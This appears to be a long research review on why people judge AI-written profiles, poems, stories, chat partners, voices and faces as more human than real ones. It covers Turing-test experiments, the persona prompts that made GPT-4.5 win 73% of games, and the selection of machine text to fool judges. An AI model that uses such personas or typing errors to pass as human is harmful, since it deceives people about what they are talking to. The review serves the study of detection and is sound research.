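Judges correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of a machine. They also took rare word pairs, long words and grammatical problems as signs of a machine, although all three were more common in human profiles. Rare word pairs were the most informative cue. First-person pronouns and words about family made a profile seem human but were about equally common in human and machine profiles.

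Jakesch and colleagues did not report G, but one can estimate it from their odds ratios. If all 15 cues are on the same scale and independent of one another, G is about 0.08. This is only a rough figure because real cues overlap, but it fits the near-chance accuracy well. Judges' idea of machine writing was almost unrelated to how the machine profiles differed from the human ones.

These results support one of the four explanations for the effect, that people have a mistaken idea of how machines write. Participants seem to have expected machine text to be clumsy and impersonal and to use odd words. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people picked up such ideas from the media and other social settings.

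An accurate idea of how machines write also changes over time. Jakesch's participants tended to take grammatical problems as a sign of a machine, though some said errors made a profile seem human. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 chat test, errors made GPT-4 more convincing. Lancaster University's *Text editions*, which describes a dataset of such judgments, notes that polish, repetition and formulaic structure can seem like signs of a machine. But human writing can contain all of them, and users can prompt a model to avoid them.

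### Machine text chosen to seem human

The effect appeared only in the last three experiments, where Jakesch and colleagues used what they had learned about judges to select machine profiles. They had GPT-2 and GPT-3 write many new profiles and scored each with a classifier, in this case a program trained to predict whether people would call a text human. They kept the top fifth and drew 100 profiles from it for each of the three settings. New participants then read these alongside ordinary machine profiles and real ones.

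Participants called the selected machine profiles human 65.7% of the time and the real ones 51.7%, which gives a d′ of about −0.36. For freelancers' profiles, the rate for selected machine text reached 71%. Participants called the unselected machine profiles human 51.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the real ones. The models did not naturally sound more human than people, and the higher rate came only from selecting which of their texts the judges saw.

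The classifiers correctly predicted only about 58% of individual judgments in the main experiments. That was enough, because selection only requires finding texts that most judges lean towards calling human. In terms of the lens model, selection changed what the cues indicated but not how much weight judges gave them. Once the machine profiles had more of the features that judges associate with people, relying on those features led judges to the wrong answer.

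Jakesch and colleagues did not select the human profiles in the same way. Human and machine profiles scored equally before selection, so the top fifth of human profiles might well have scored about 66% too. The comparison is a fair demonstration of what a deceiver could do, since a deceiver can generate a thousand profiles and discard most of them, but it is not a fair measure of how human machine writing seems in general. Jones and Bergen's 2026 test has a milder version of the same imbalance because it used a pre-tested persona.

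One selected freelancer profile begins, "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two," and goes on to say that the writer enjoys many things and is "a master at none". The real profile printed beside it lists 19 years in journalism. The selected profile may sound more like a person, but it is not typical of freelancers advertising for work. A single example proves little, but this one fits the idea of exaggerated human signals better than the idea of a plain average. The exaggeration would work because people have a mistaken picture of machines. To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure whether the selected profiles mention family more than the typical real profile does, or only as much.

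Jakesch and colleagues suggest changing the machines instead of training the judges. Developers could give AI systems a recognisable "accent", so that the cues people already rely on become valid. According to Stanford HAI, Hancock compared this to effortlessly hearing which part of a country someone comes from.

### Poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT

In 2024 Porter and Machery, of the University of Pittsburgh, published an experiment that found the effect without selecting among the machine's poems. They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet, keeping the first five it produced. Each of the 1,634 participants read one poet's five poems and the five imitations, and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one.

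Participants were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments. Half the poems were by human poets, so participants called the machine's poems human about seven percentage points more often than the poets' own. The effect is small (d′ of roughly −0.17) but far too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size. The five poems that participants least often called human were all by human poets. More confident participants were slightly more likely to be wrong.

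Porter and Machery cite an experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which readers could pick out GPT-2's poems when the researchers chose them at random, but not when a person had chosen the best ones. Poems by ChatGPT 3.5, itself now an old model, already passed as human without this selection.

To explain their result, Porter and Machery ran a second experiment with 696 new participants and ten of the poems, five by poets and five AI imitations. They told one group that people had written all the poems, told another that AI had, and told a third group nothing. Participants rated each poem for overall quality and 13 other things, such as rhythm, beauty and how well it conveyed a mood. On a seven-point scale, the AI poems scored about one point higher for quality than the poets' poems. Poems labelled as human-written scored 0.8 points higher than poems labelled as AI-written.

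The third group also guessed the author of each poem. When Porter and Machery controlled for each reader's ratings, the machine's poems were no longer more likely to be judged human. They conclude that readers expect to like human poems more, find the machine's simple ones easier to enjoy, and take their enjoyment as a sign of a human author. This is the liking explanation, and the study is the best evidence for it.

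The statistics cannot establish whether higher ratings led participants to guess that a person wrote a poem, or the reverse. The labels' 0.8-point effect shows that believing a person wrote a poem raises its ratings. Participants in the third group rated each poem before guessing, but after the first poem they knew that a guess was coming. Some may have already decided that a poem was by a person and rated it more generously for that reason, which would produce much the same data.

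Readers' understanding of the poems may also explain both. In the first experiment, participants who gave reasons wrote some variant of "doesn't make sense" about human poems 144 times and about machine poems 29 times. If readers believe that machines write nonsense, a baffling poem will seem machine-made whether or not they like it. This explanation again depends on a mistaken idea of machines. Nonsense was a valid cue for the profiles that GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote, but readers who relied on it for these poems would tend to guess wrong.

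The evidence on rhyme is similarly ambiguous. Every line rhymed in 89% of the machine's poems and 40% of the poets', and there were signs that rhyme made readers more likely to say "human". Porter and Machery suggest that readers underestimated how well machines can rhyme. A supporter of prototype theory could reply that when most people think of a poem, they think of one that rhymes throughout. No separate group rated how typical the poems were, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

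### Whether famous poets are a fair comparison

One objection to calling machine poetry "more human than human" on the basis of these experiments is that the human poems were a strange sample. Chaucer wrote in a form of English that modern readers struggle with, and a T. S. Eliot poem in the second experiment makes fun of a defunct Boston newspaper and mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist. About 90% of the participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. Poems by ordinary people, or song lyrics, might have seemed far more human to the same readers.

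Porter and Machery accept most of the facts behind this objection, since their own explanation depends on the human poems being difficult. But the objection narrows their conclusion, because the effect they found may come from the difference between easy and hard texts rather than between machine and human ones. They report that the share of "human" answers hardly varied from poet to poet. That figure combines the real poems and the imitations, so we can't tell from it whether readers of Lasky were fooled as often as readers of Chaucer.

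The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test with accessible human writers. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes how he posted eight stories of about 350 words each in 2025 and asked readers to rate them and guess which were by AI. Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron wrote the human stories. According to Lawrence (2025), the four have sold around 15 million books between them.

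The 964 voters rated the AI stories higher on average. As a group, they got the origin of three stories right and three wrong, and were undecided about the other two. They preferred the AI stories without clearly judging them more human, which fits poorly with the idea that liking a text leads directly to judging it human. Eight stories are too few for a firm conclusion, and the voters followed a novelist's blog. Lawrence also points out that flash fiction is hard to do well and not what his readers usually choose. He expects human writers to win easily with novellas.

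*Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) found that readers slightly preferred two stories by ChatGPT-4o to one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. The study adds little evidence because it had only 20 readers and one human story, again by a celebrated author.

Whether people prefer machine text also depends partly on their experience as readers and on how the model was trained. The University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) summarises work in which writing experts preferred human stories to those that AI wrote from simple instructions, while many everyday readers preferred the AI's. After the researchers trained the AI on an author's books, even experts often preferred its writing.

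The human-written profiles used by Jakesch and colleagues provide the best check on the objection because they were a random sample of what real people had written. Unselected machine text had no advantage over them. The study used older models and a different genre, so it is not closely matched with the poetry study. Still, the objection holds up well enough that the poetry result should not be generalized to all human writing.

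### Short stories with true and false labels

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, of Villanova University, published a larger study of fiction in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. They had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. They told each reader that the story was by a person or by AI, sometimes falsely. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher for quality and engagement, but also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that AI stories labeled as human received the highest ratings.

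The poetry study found the same pattern, and Weisberg's explanation is similar. She finds the AI stories clearer and more direct, and notes that they usually stated their themes instead of leaving readers to infer them. The penalty for an AI label is well established. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes research by Berg, Raj and Seamans that found the penalty across 16 experiments with 27,000 participants.

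In two further experiments, 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and chose the one they thought a person had written. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. The abstract of the preprint, *Bot or not*, describes both results as no better than chance. This is true, but only the 52% is close to what guessing would give. In the other experiment, readers picked ChatGPT's story as the human one about 60% of the time, a d′ of about −0.36. If each experiment had roughly half of the 905 participants, guessing would very rarely produce a score as low as 40%.

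The effect appeared in one experiment but not in the other. With only a few human and machine stories, one unusually mechanical human story or one unusually warm machine story could account for the difference. The large number of readers makes the judgments of these stories reliable, but six stories are too few to represent fiction in general.

The study supports two premises of the liking explanation, that readers enjoy the machine's stories more and that they expect to enjoy human ones more. It does not test whether readers who enjoyed a story were more inclined to call it human, because one group rated the stories and another guessed who wrote them. If enjoyment reliably decided the guesses, accuracy should have been below 50% in both experiments.

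Some of the results fit the mistaken-idea account better. People who said they knew AI well were better at spotting the human story, while expertise in literature made no difference. If readers were going wrong only because of what they enjoyed, it is hard to see why familiarity with chatbots would help. It makes sense if they were going wrong because of what they expected of chatbots. (Experienced annotators, who do much better still, belong to a later part of the story.)

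### Advice from people who are trying to sound human

In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) criticise the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues because the people whose online profiles were collected had no incentive to show that they were not machines. They add that people writing a dating profile mainly want to make a good impression, which may leave little room to sound like themselves. Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues therefore set a different task and gave people the chance to compete.

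In the first study, 530 people wrote at least 500 characters of advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble because of cheating or a move to another continent. GPT-4 wrote the same number of texts from the same instructions. For both people and GPT-4, half of the instructions added that readers would try to identify AI-generated texts and that the goal was to come across as human. New participants then rated every text from 1 (definitely AI-generated) to 5 (definitely human-written).

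The extra instruction raised GPT-4's average rating by 39% and the human writers' by 3%, which was not significant. A second study found the same for advice. In a third, Kleinberg and colleagues asked some writers to avoid sounding like a language model, in case people were confused by a request to seem human. This did not help people either, but it helped the model about as much as the original wording had. The human texts averaged about 3.5 out of 5, so their ratings could have risen.

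Even so, people stayed ahead of the machine in all three studies. With ordinary instructions, human texts were rated higher than machine texts in 83% to 88% of random pairs, depending on the study. When both people and machines were trying to sound human, the figure fell to between 62% and 69%. Each rating was an average from about three judges, so a single judge would do somewhat worse. GPT-4o, a newer model at the time, did no better than GPT-4. Stronger models have since replaced both, so these figures for the human lead are out of date.

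Human text also seemed more human than machine text in a more recent study, *A moral Turing test* (2026). Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and tried to tell whether a person or a language model had written them. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%.

People and GPT-4 responded differently to the instruction. People have little practice at writing for a suspicious reader, while Kleinberg and colleagues conclude from an analysis of the texts that GPT-4 applies an implicit representation of what human writing is like. This conclusion gives some support to the prototype explanation, since a model that can aim at a summary of human writing could in principle write more typically human text than most people do. GPT-4 did not do so in these studies, and it may equally have been using a summary of what judges believe about machines.

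The results also depended on the task. When writers described a friend's relationship instead of giving advice, the human lead was only about half as large, and telling GPT-4 to sound human made no significant difference. A dry description probably leaves little room for personality, whether a person or a model writes it.

In a fourth study, Kleinberg and colleagues tested the popular idea that empathy makes writing seem human. They told GPT-4o to show empathy in half of its advice, by understanding the friend's feelings, sharing them and showing that it cared. Readers found this advice more empathetic but less human, with an average humanness rating of 2.62 out of 5, compared with 3.02 for advice written without the instruction.

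This is one of the few experiments in which researchers increased a single supposedly human quality. Its result is evidence against the simplest version of the exaggeration account, in which more warmth always makes a text seem more human. Participants in Jakesch's study had associated warm and genuine language with people. But by 2024 readers had encountered ChatGPT, and a paragraph of careful sympathy may have reminded them of it.

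## Live conversations with people and machines

Passing as human should be harder for a machine in a live conversation than in a profile or a short story, because a judge can follow up a vague answer or set a trap. Results of recent live tests vary widely. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, while judges in another experiment identified the machine in 36 of 37 games.

### Early chatbots and the people mistaken for them

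Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described the rule-based chatbot ELIZA in 1966. Its most famous script imitates a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Many users still credited it with understanding and empathy, as Rathi, Bergen and Jones recount in *Judging the Judges* (2025). Critics of the Turing test often cite this "ELIZA effect" as evidence that people are too gullible to serve as judges. But people can feel understood by a program without believing it is human, and judges who compare ELIZA with a real person usually identify the person as the human.

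Some judges in the Loebner Prize contests made the opposite mistake and took human witnesses, whom the organisers called confederates, for machines. At the first contest, in 1991, judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a machine three times. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber reported in 1994 that one judge had thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Huma Shah, Kevin Warwick and colleagues have studied such mistakes, which they call the "confederate effect".

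Clay's judge seems to have thought of computers as stores of facts, although no program of the time could have discussed Shakespeare as Clay did. A judge with a mistaken idea of machines can therefore take a person for one, even when the machines converse poorly. Such mistakes did not make judges prefer the machines overall. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) note in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that no program ever won the contest's silver medal, which required fooling half of the judges in a three-party game.

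The contests also showed that some people seem more human than others. The organisers gave an award to the most convincing human witness. The writer Brian Christian won it in 2009 and wrote a book about how he prepared.

In 2014, the organisers of a London event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. They used the 30% pass mark that some people derive from Turing's prediction, so the result was far from a preference for the machine. The chatbot played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that this may have made judges more forgiving of its limited conversation. Researchers have since had much more capable models play young characters.

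### GPT-4.5 against real people

Jones and Bergen ran their three-party test first with 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They released the results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and sent the first message in each. After at most five minutes, the judge gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason. Conversations were typically eight messages long. Participants did not find out after each game whether they had been right.

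The introverted, slangy persona was 19 years old, answered in few words and had little general knowledge. The table gives the machines' win rates over the 1,023 games.

| Machine | All games | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% | 28% | 42% |
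| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses in both groups by far more than chance would explain. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B clearly beat them among the online workers but lost slightly in the other group, for an overall rate of 56%. Whether the effect appears can therefore depend on who takes part, even with the same model and persona. No machine without the persona scored above 50% in either group, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA.

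Jones and Bergen suggest that the students were better judges because they had more in common with the human witnesses, and could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Students also asked more about logic and maths, while online workers asked more about emotions and more often tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But students did better with almost every type of question, so the choice of questions can't be the main reason.

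The human witnesses may also have made a difference. The students' average age was 21 and the online workers' was 39. A machine playing a 19-year-old may stand out less beside real students, and a middle-aged person's carefully punctuated message may look more like an AI assistant's. Each group supplied its own judges and witnesses, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Jones and Bergen explain GPT-4.5's advantage by saying that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI, and a machine can beat people on either count. They add that if both witnesses were people, judges might still favour one for their personality or way of writing. A machine that wins most of its games has to seem more human than most of the participants it meets, but it doesn't have to do anything beyond human ability. Without games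 between two people, we can't tell whether some participants would also have won 73% of the time.

They also wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. In the advice-writing experiments by Kleinberg and colleagues, asking people to sound human barely improved the ratings of their writing. But those writers weren't given a character to play, so the question is still open.

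### What the judges asked and noticed

Turing imagined judges asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but in Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61%, asking about the witness's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19%, they asked whether the witness was human.

Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to override a model's instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that a model's training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so answers about such experiences may be easy to imitate.

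When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited a witness's writing style (27% of games), such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many cited only a feeling. Their verdicts were most accurate when they cited how a witness handled questions, or said that a witness didn't know something an AI should know.

The accuracy figures combine all six machines, so that last cue needs some caution. Ignorance may be a good sign of a person when the alternative is GPT-4o without a persona, but a poor one when the machine is playing someone who knows little. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models were winning because they made mistakes the way a human would. His explanation fits the judges' comments about errors, but the experiment did not vary the number of mistakes separately from the rest of the persona.

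Many of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human said that the witness was sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. They apparently expected a machine to behave like a polite, helpful assistant. Some were probably inattentive or gullible, as Jones and Bergen acknowledge, but inattention alone would explain ELIZA's 23% win rate only if nearly half of the judges who met it had guessed at random.

This is hard to explain by typicality, since ELIZA's replies are not typical of human conversation. It fits the idea that judges' beliefs about machines mislead them. The judges' stated reasons are not conclusive, though, because people often justify a choice after making it.

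### Can style alone win?

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa scored above 50% only with the persona, so one could object that they won through superficial tricks, such as using grammar and vocabulary that judges don't expect from an AI. Jones and Bergen concede that the judges' attention to style partly supports this objection. They reply that the judge compares the machine directly with a person in every game, so a successful machine must seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. They think such tricks alone could not make a machine win, although it might lose for superficial reasons.

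The reply does not follow from the design of the test. A judge who still thinks machines can't write casually will pick a sufficiently casual machine over most people.

In the Finnish experiment, judges made this mistake. They saw a person's answer and a machine's answer side by side after each question, and in 23 cases they cited colloquial language as a sign of the human. *Cultural Competence in Context* reports that they were right in two of these cases, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. One judge mistook the machine's answer for the person's because it was missing a comma and used a spoken form of a verb, roughly equivalent to "gonna".

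The evidence better supports a weaker version of Jones and Bergen's reply. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had the same persona, yet GPT-4.5 won far more of its games, a difference much too large to be chance. The tiny Llama model that Rahimov and colleagues tested also had a humanlike persona, but people usually identified it as the machine in side-by-side games. ELIZA, which has little beyond simple tricks, lost more than three-quarters of its games.

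A persona seems to work only when the model can sustain it through a conversation. Still, GPT-4.5 lost without the persona and won with it. Jones and Bergen tested the persona's instructions together, so their results don't show whether the slang, the short answers or the lack of knowledge mattered most.

### Judging a conversation from the transcript

Rathi and colleagues ran a displaced test, in which new judges read other people's conversations. They sampled 500 transcripts from the 2023 test, half of them with human witnesses, and showed them to students, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The judges who had held the conversations correctly identified whether the witness was human or machine 64.8% of the time. The students were right 48.6% of the time, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%.

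The students' overall accuracy was slightly below 50%, but the difference is too small to mean much, especially since the figure depends on which machines were in the sample. The stronger evidence is that the students called the best GPT-4 witness human more often than they did real people. The gap was even wider when GPT-4 was the judge: it called that witness human in 71% of cases and real people in only 35%. But both model judges identified ELIZA as a machine every time, and the students did so 85% of the time, so none of these judges was simply calling every machine human.

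The students became more accurate as they read more transcripts, although nobody told them whether they had been right. Many said they first treated formality or good grammar as signs of a machine, and later looked for slang that was out of place or overdone. We would expect this change if they started with an outdated idea of machines and reading the transcripts corrected it.

The readers and the original judges had come from different populations, so the replication in *Judging the Judges* used students from the same university for both roles. The live judges were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking questions therefore helped much less than it had seemed to in the first experiment. Rathi and colleagues consider the possibility that judges do not know which questions would expose a machine.

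Accuracy was not below chance this time, but readers again called the best machine human more often than they did real people. They called GPT-4o human 84% of the time when its prompt told it to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. They called real people human 73% of the time, which gives a d′ of about −0.4. Jones and Bergen report that the live judges also favored this version of GPT-4o, calling it human 77% of the time and people 71%. This live difference could easily be chance, because it includes only 63 conversations with that version.

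In the replication, the prompt again made a large difference. Readers called GPT-4o human 64% of the time when it played someone sarcastic and moody, and 30% when its prompt only asked it to persuade the judge that it was human. Readers did not improve with practice this time, which weakens the evidence that people correct their ideas about machines just by reading transcripts.

### More time to decide

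Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses at once, so Jones and Bergen repeated their test with a fixed limit of 15 minutes. The 205 participants, again from Prolific, played 396 games, and the typical conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 played the persona.

GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was barely statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests. The fall from GPT-4.5's 76% among online workers to GPT-5's 59% can't be attributed to time alone, because the model changed too.

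LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison. Among online workers, LLaMa's win rate dropped from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could be due to chance, but together they suggest that longer conversations help judges a little. Another possible explanation is that the judges in the later experiment were more used to chatbots.

Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit. At the University of Canterbury, they ran 37 three-party games in which GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4.5, played a student. Participants came to the university, practised with the chat system and played only one game each. The researchers excluded people from computer science and philosophy because Turing had said that judges should not be experts on machines. The judges identified the machine in 36 of the 37 games, taking 14 minutes on average. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that machines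 may have done well in other studies because of short time limits.

Their data do little to support this explanation. The few judges who decided within five minutes were all correct, and the length of a game did not predict whether its verdict was right. However, one wrong verdict in 37 games is too few to show why judges make mistakes.

The prompt is a more likely explanation. Its instructions to GPT-4-Turbo were to use formal language, keep answers to two sentences, seldom ask questions and make frequent grammatical errors. The resulting persona, a formal student who makes mistakes, is very different from the terse 19-year-old in Jones and Bergen's test. GPT-4o, a newer model, lost 79% of its five-minute games without a persona. Most of the Canterbury result is therefore unsurprising even without the extra time. Participants came in person for a single game, and their attention may account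 for some of the rest.

A better test of how time affects detection would give a machine GPT-4.5's persona in games with no time limit. Without such a test, the Canterbury result shows that people can reliably detect a particular machine with a particular prompt, but not that GPT-4.5 would have lost if the judges had had longer.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran the game Turing used to introduce his idea, in which a man pretends to be a woman and a real woman tries to help the judge. The judges took 24 minutes on average and were right in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is statistically no different from guessing. Turing asked whether a judge would be wrong as often with a machine as in this game, so Temtsin and colleagues use the game as their benchmark. The result also shows that long conversations don't guarantee accuracy when the impostor is skilled.

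### Shared language and familiar people

The researchers in Finland expected a shared background to help their judges. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In earlier games with human impostors, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the majority. Before collecting any data, the researchers therefore predicted that judges would identify ChatGPT 5.2 more often than not.

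Their 36 participants did no better than chance in May 2026. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each, so the exchanges were not much longer than in San Diego's five-minute games. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer with an instruction to match it, which removed one possible clue. ChatGPT had written the rest of its own instructions, which described a casual young Finn who hesitates, forgets details and uses everyday expressions.

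Judges' accuracy depended on what they relied on. Verdicts based on language were wrong more often than right, largely because of the mistake about colloquial Finnish. When judges looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings, they were right somewhat more often than wrong. They did better still when they tried to exploit known weaknesses of language models, although that result fell just short of statistical significance.

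In earlier Finnish research with human impostors, language was the most reliable cue. Fluency is good evidence of group membership when an impostor needs years of contact to learn how the group speaks, but much weaker evidence when the impostor is a language model. The judges knew Finnish well enough, but they wrongly assumed that a machine couldn't write colloquially, and this erased whatever advantage their other cues gave them.

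Judges who know the witness personally have even more information to use. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of a team member's messages to build a system that imitates that person. Twenty friends and colleagues then chatted with the system and the real person together, and 13 correctly identified the person. This result is statistically consistent with guessing, but also with an accuracy of about 80%. In ten other games, the system competed against a friend who was also imitating the team member, and judges chose the system seven times.

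The rules limited how much the judges could use what they knew. Each group had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, and could not ask unrelated personal questions. Wellyanto and colleagues describe earlier research in which acquaintances detected imitations that strangers found much more convincing. A shared past probably helps most when a judge can ask about it. Jones and Bergen's students were free to do so, but still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in 69% of games.

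### Evidence on newer models

ChatGPT 5.2 is newer than any model in Jones and Bergen's experiments, and it matched people in Finland without beating them. The test in Finland used a different prompt and language, so the comparison doesn't show whether newer models produce the effect more or less strongly. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions in which 17 people and 19 language models judged one another. People and models were sometimes hard to tell apart, but the experiment was too small to show whether judges preferred the machines.

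Paired written answers give a clearer comparison of two generations of GPT models. Zhao and colleagues collected explanations of short stories about irony, deception and misunderstanding from people and from GPT models, then showed judges one of each. When asked to choose the human answer, human judges had a d′ of 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 was much harder to detect, but the judges still chose the human answer more often than not.

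The judges did better against GPT-5 when asked to choose the machine's answer, with a d′ of 0.77. Asking for the machine's answer is in principle equivalent to asking for the human's, since identifying one identifies the other, but the wording may lead judges to look for different things. Jones and Bergen asked which witness was human, so their judges might have been somewhat more accurate if asked which was the machine.

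### Speech

The effect has not carried over to spoken conversation. For *Human or Machine?*, researchers recorded people talking to nine speech systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude current in 2025, and collected conversations between people. The recordings of people with machines typically lasted 20 to 60 seconds. Listeners, 397 in all, judged whether the second speaker was human. They called the machines human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

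The researchers tried to make the task difficult. They gave some systems a human role, threw out recordings in which a system revealed what it was, and removed many human conversations with interruptions, which the machines could not yet imitate. The listeners also could not ask questions, but they still detected the machines easily, so the medium matters more here than interaction or time.

The systems' main problem was how they sounded. Separate ratings put them close to people in logic and in remembering the conversation, but well behind in rhythm, intonation and emotional expression. They rarely hesitated, said "um" or took an audible breath. A machine needs none of these in a typed chat, where a few typing errors can suggest a casual human writer.

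Experience with AI also helped listeners. Those most familiar with it were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those least familiar. In Jones and Bergen's typed games, knowledge of language models made no consistent difference. Perhaps an artificial voice is easier to learn to recognise than an artificial writing style. The researchers in the listening study also used text-to-speech software to read out written dialogues, some adapted from real human conversations. Listeners took these for human more often than most of the speech systems, but less often than real people.

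## Faces and voices, where typicality was measured directly

Researchers can measure how average each face is, then check whether judges call the more average faces human. Experiments on text have rarely done this, so faces provide the most direct test so far of whether typicality explains the effect, as prototype theory suggests.

### Faces as points around an average

In 1991 the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed that people represent faces as points in a space with many dimensions. Nobody knows exactly what the dimensions are, but the average face lies at the centre, and the further a face is from it, the more unusual it looks. According to the theory, average faces lie closer together than distinctive ones, so people easily confuse and forget them, but also find them familiar and attractive.

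Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, expected the image generator StyleGAN2 to produce faces near the centre, because such programs favour the most common patterns in their training pictures. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, describe how a technique called truncation strengthens this tendency. StyleGAN2 makes each face from a list of random numbers, and truncation moves those numbers towards their average, which gives cleaner but less varied pictures.

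Making each feature of a face moderately closer to average can make the whole face unusually average. Suppose faces vary independently on ten dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a generator shrinks every deviation by 30%. A typical real face is then √10 ≈ 3.2 from the average face, and a typical generated face is 0.7 × 3.2 ≈ 2.2 from it. Only about one real face in ten is that close. With 50 dimensions, only about one in a thousand would be as close as a typical generated face.

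Face-space theory therefore predicts that AI faces will be more average, familiar and attractive than real ones, and less memorable. This explains the effect only if judges also treat averageness as a sign of a real person.

### An effect limited to White faces

Miller and colleagues began by reanalysing an experiment in which Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid had found AI faces indistinguishable from real ones. The overall result hid a difference between White faces and others. The 315 participants judged White AI faces to be human 69.5% of the time and real White faces 52.2% of the time. For other faces, the figures were 50.5% for AI and 51.3% for real.

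In a new experiment, 124 White adults from the United States each judged 50 AI faces and 50 real ones, all White. The researchers had matched the two sets for posture and expression and excluded AI images with obvious faults. Participants called the AI faces human 65.9% of the time and the real ones 51.1%, with an average d′ of −0.49. The three faces most often judged human were AI-generated, and four of the five most often judged to be AI were real.

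Miller and colleagues attribute the difference between groups to StyleGAN2's training pictures. About 69% of them showed White people, so the program may have learned the regularities of White faces best. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same generator on equal numbers of faces from each group. The participants' own race seems a less likely reason, since White and non-White participants in the original experiment did not differ reliably in their judgments of White faces.

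Participants who made more mistakes about AI faces tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.39). With real faces, the more confident participants made slightly fewer mistakes. Response bias could explain both results if confident people answered "human" more often. But on a measure that corrects for this bias, participants who were worst at telling the faces apart also had the least insight into their mistakes. We would expect this if people were confidently relying on misleading cues.

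### The features that misled judges

To find those cues, Miller and colleagues had 610 other people rate the same faces. Each person rated one of 14 attributes, such as symmetry or how alive the eyes looked, without knowing that any faces were artificial. Together, the ratings explained 62% of the variation in how often the first group had called each face human.

The researchers then fitted a lens model to the ratings and verdicts. AI faces were rated as better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than real faces. Judges took all three features as signs of a real person, although here they indicated the opposite. Proportions misled them most, accounting for about 70% of the three features' combined influence.

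Judges used some other cues correctly. AI faces were more attractive and symmetrical than real ones, and judges were less likely to call attractive or symmetrical faces human when the other ratings were equal. Smooth skin made judges even less likely to call a face human, but it had little influence on accuracy because it did not reliably separate AI faces from real ones.

In these results, beauty and flawless skin did not help faces pass as human, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI faces succeed by being better than real ones, or that people take whatever they like to be human. People can also trust a face more without finding it more human. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes a 2026 study in which participants found faces from a newer generator less realistic than StyleGAN2's but trusted them more. On a seven-point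 scale, the newer faces averaged 4.70 for trustworthiness, StyleGAN2's 4.36 and real faces 4.03.

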